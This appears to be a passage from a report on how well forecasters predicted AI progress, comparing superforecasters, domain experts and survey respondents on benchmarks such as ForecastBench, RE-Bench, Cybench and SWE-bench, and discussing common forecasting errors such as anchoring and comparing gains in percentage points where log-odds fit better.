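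The superforecasters and experts in that study still disagreed about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probability for each event was below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up did not close the gap. The harm event in the table is much milder, since it requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Superforecasters can agree with experts about how fast AI will advance and still doubt that it will transform or wreck the world.

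Forecasters can also predict an early date because they have a low opinion of the test. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling the superforecasters bullish for choosing 2028 as the date when AI would win. Many of them expected AI to win because so many questions were about weather, sport and financial data, or because developers enter so many systems that one would eventually win by chance. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but it quotes their reasons.

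AI has also improved quickly at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals were still ahead of the ten best AI systems in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. All three of LEAP's groups had expected AI to take longer to catch up with human forecasters, and the superforecasters' date was the closest.

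### Did these forecasters start from base rates?

The AI Digest respondents were mostly not trained forecasters, and only a few dozen explained their numbers. On RE-Bench, those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue from the tasks themselves, which give quick feedback and suit the newer reasoning models. Those who forecast less than 0.9 often said they were guessing. Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result of 1.13 fell in their range. On Cybench, respondents who ignored the trend would apparently also have done better by extrapolating it.

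Some respondents forecast a score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb steeply, but the record reached only 80.9%. A similar base rate from other benchmarks would have improved the 2021 MATH forecasts. Neither case proves much alone, but together they show that the lesson many people drew from MATH does not always hold.

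The evidence about LEAP is less direct, because the institute's summaries do not group the panel's reasons by forecasting method. But one forecast looks like anchoring on the current level. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, although the figure was already about 4.1% in late 2024. The actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd explains two personal forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to its old rate, so Todd often forecast halfway between the two. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the forecasts were too low because the faster rate continued. Todd had also compared gains in percentage points instead of log-odds, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20% (gains of 0.7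 and 0.8). A forecaster who makes this mistake will expect too little progress on a benchmark whose scores have just begun to rise, even after measuring its past progress correctly.

To learn how forecasters' methods are related to their accuracy, researchers would need many more forecasts that include written reasons and resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who was right. LEAP already collects forecasts and written reasons, and many of its questions about 2026 resolve at the end of December.
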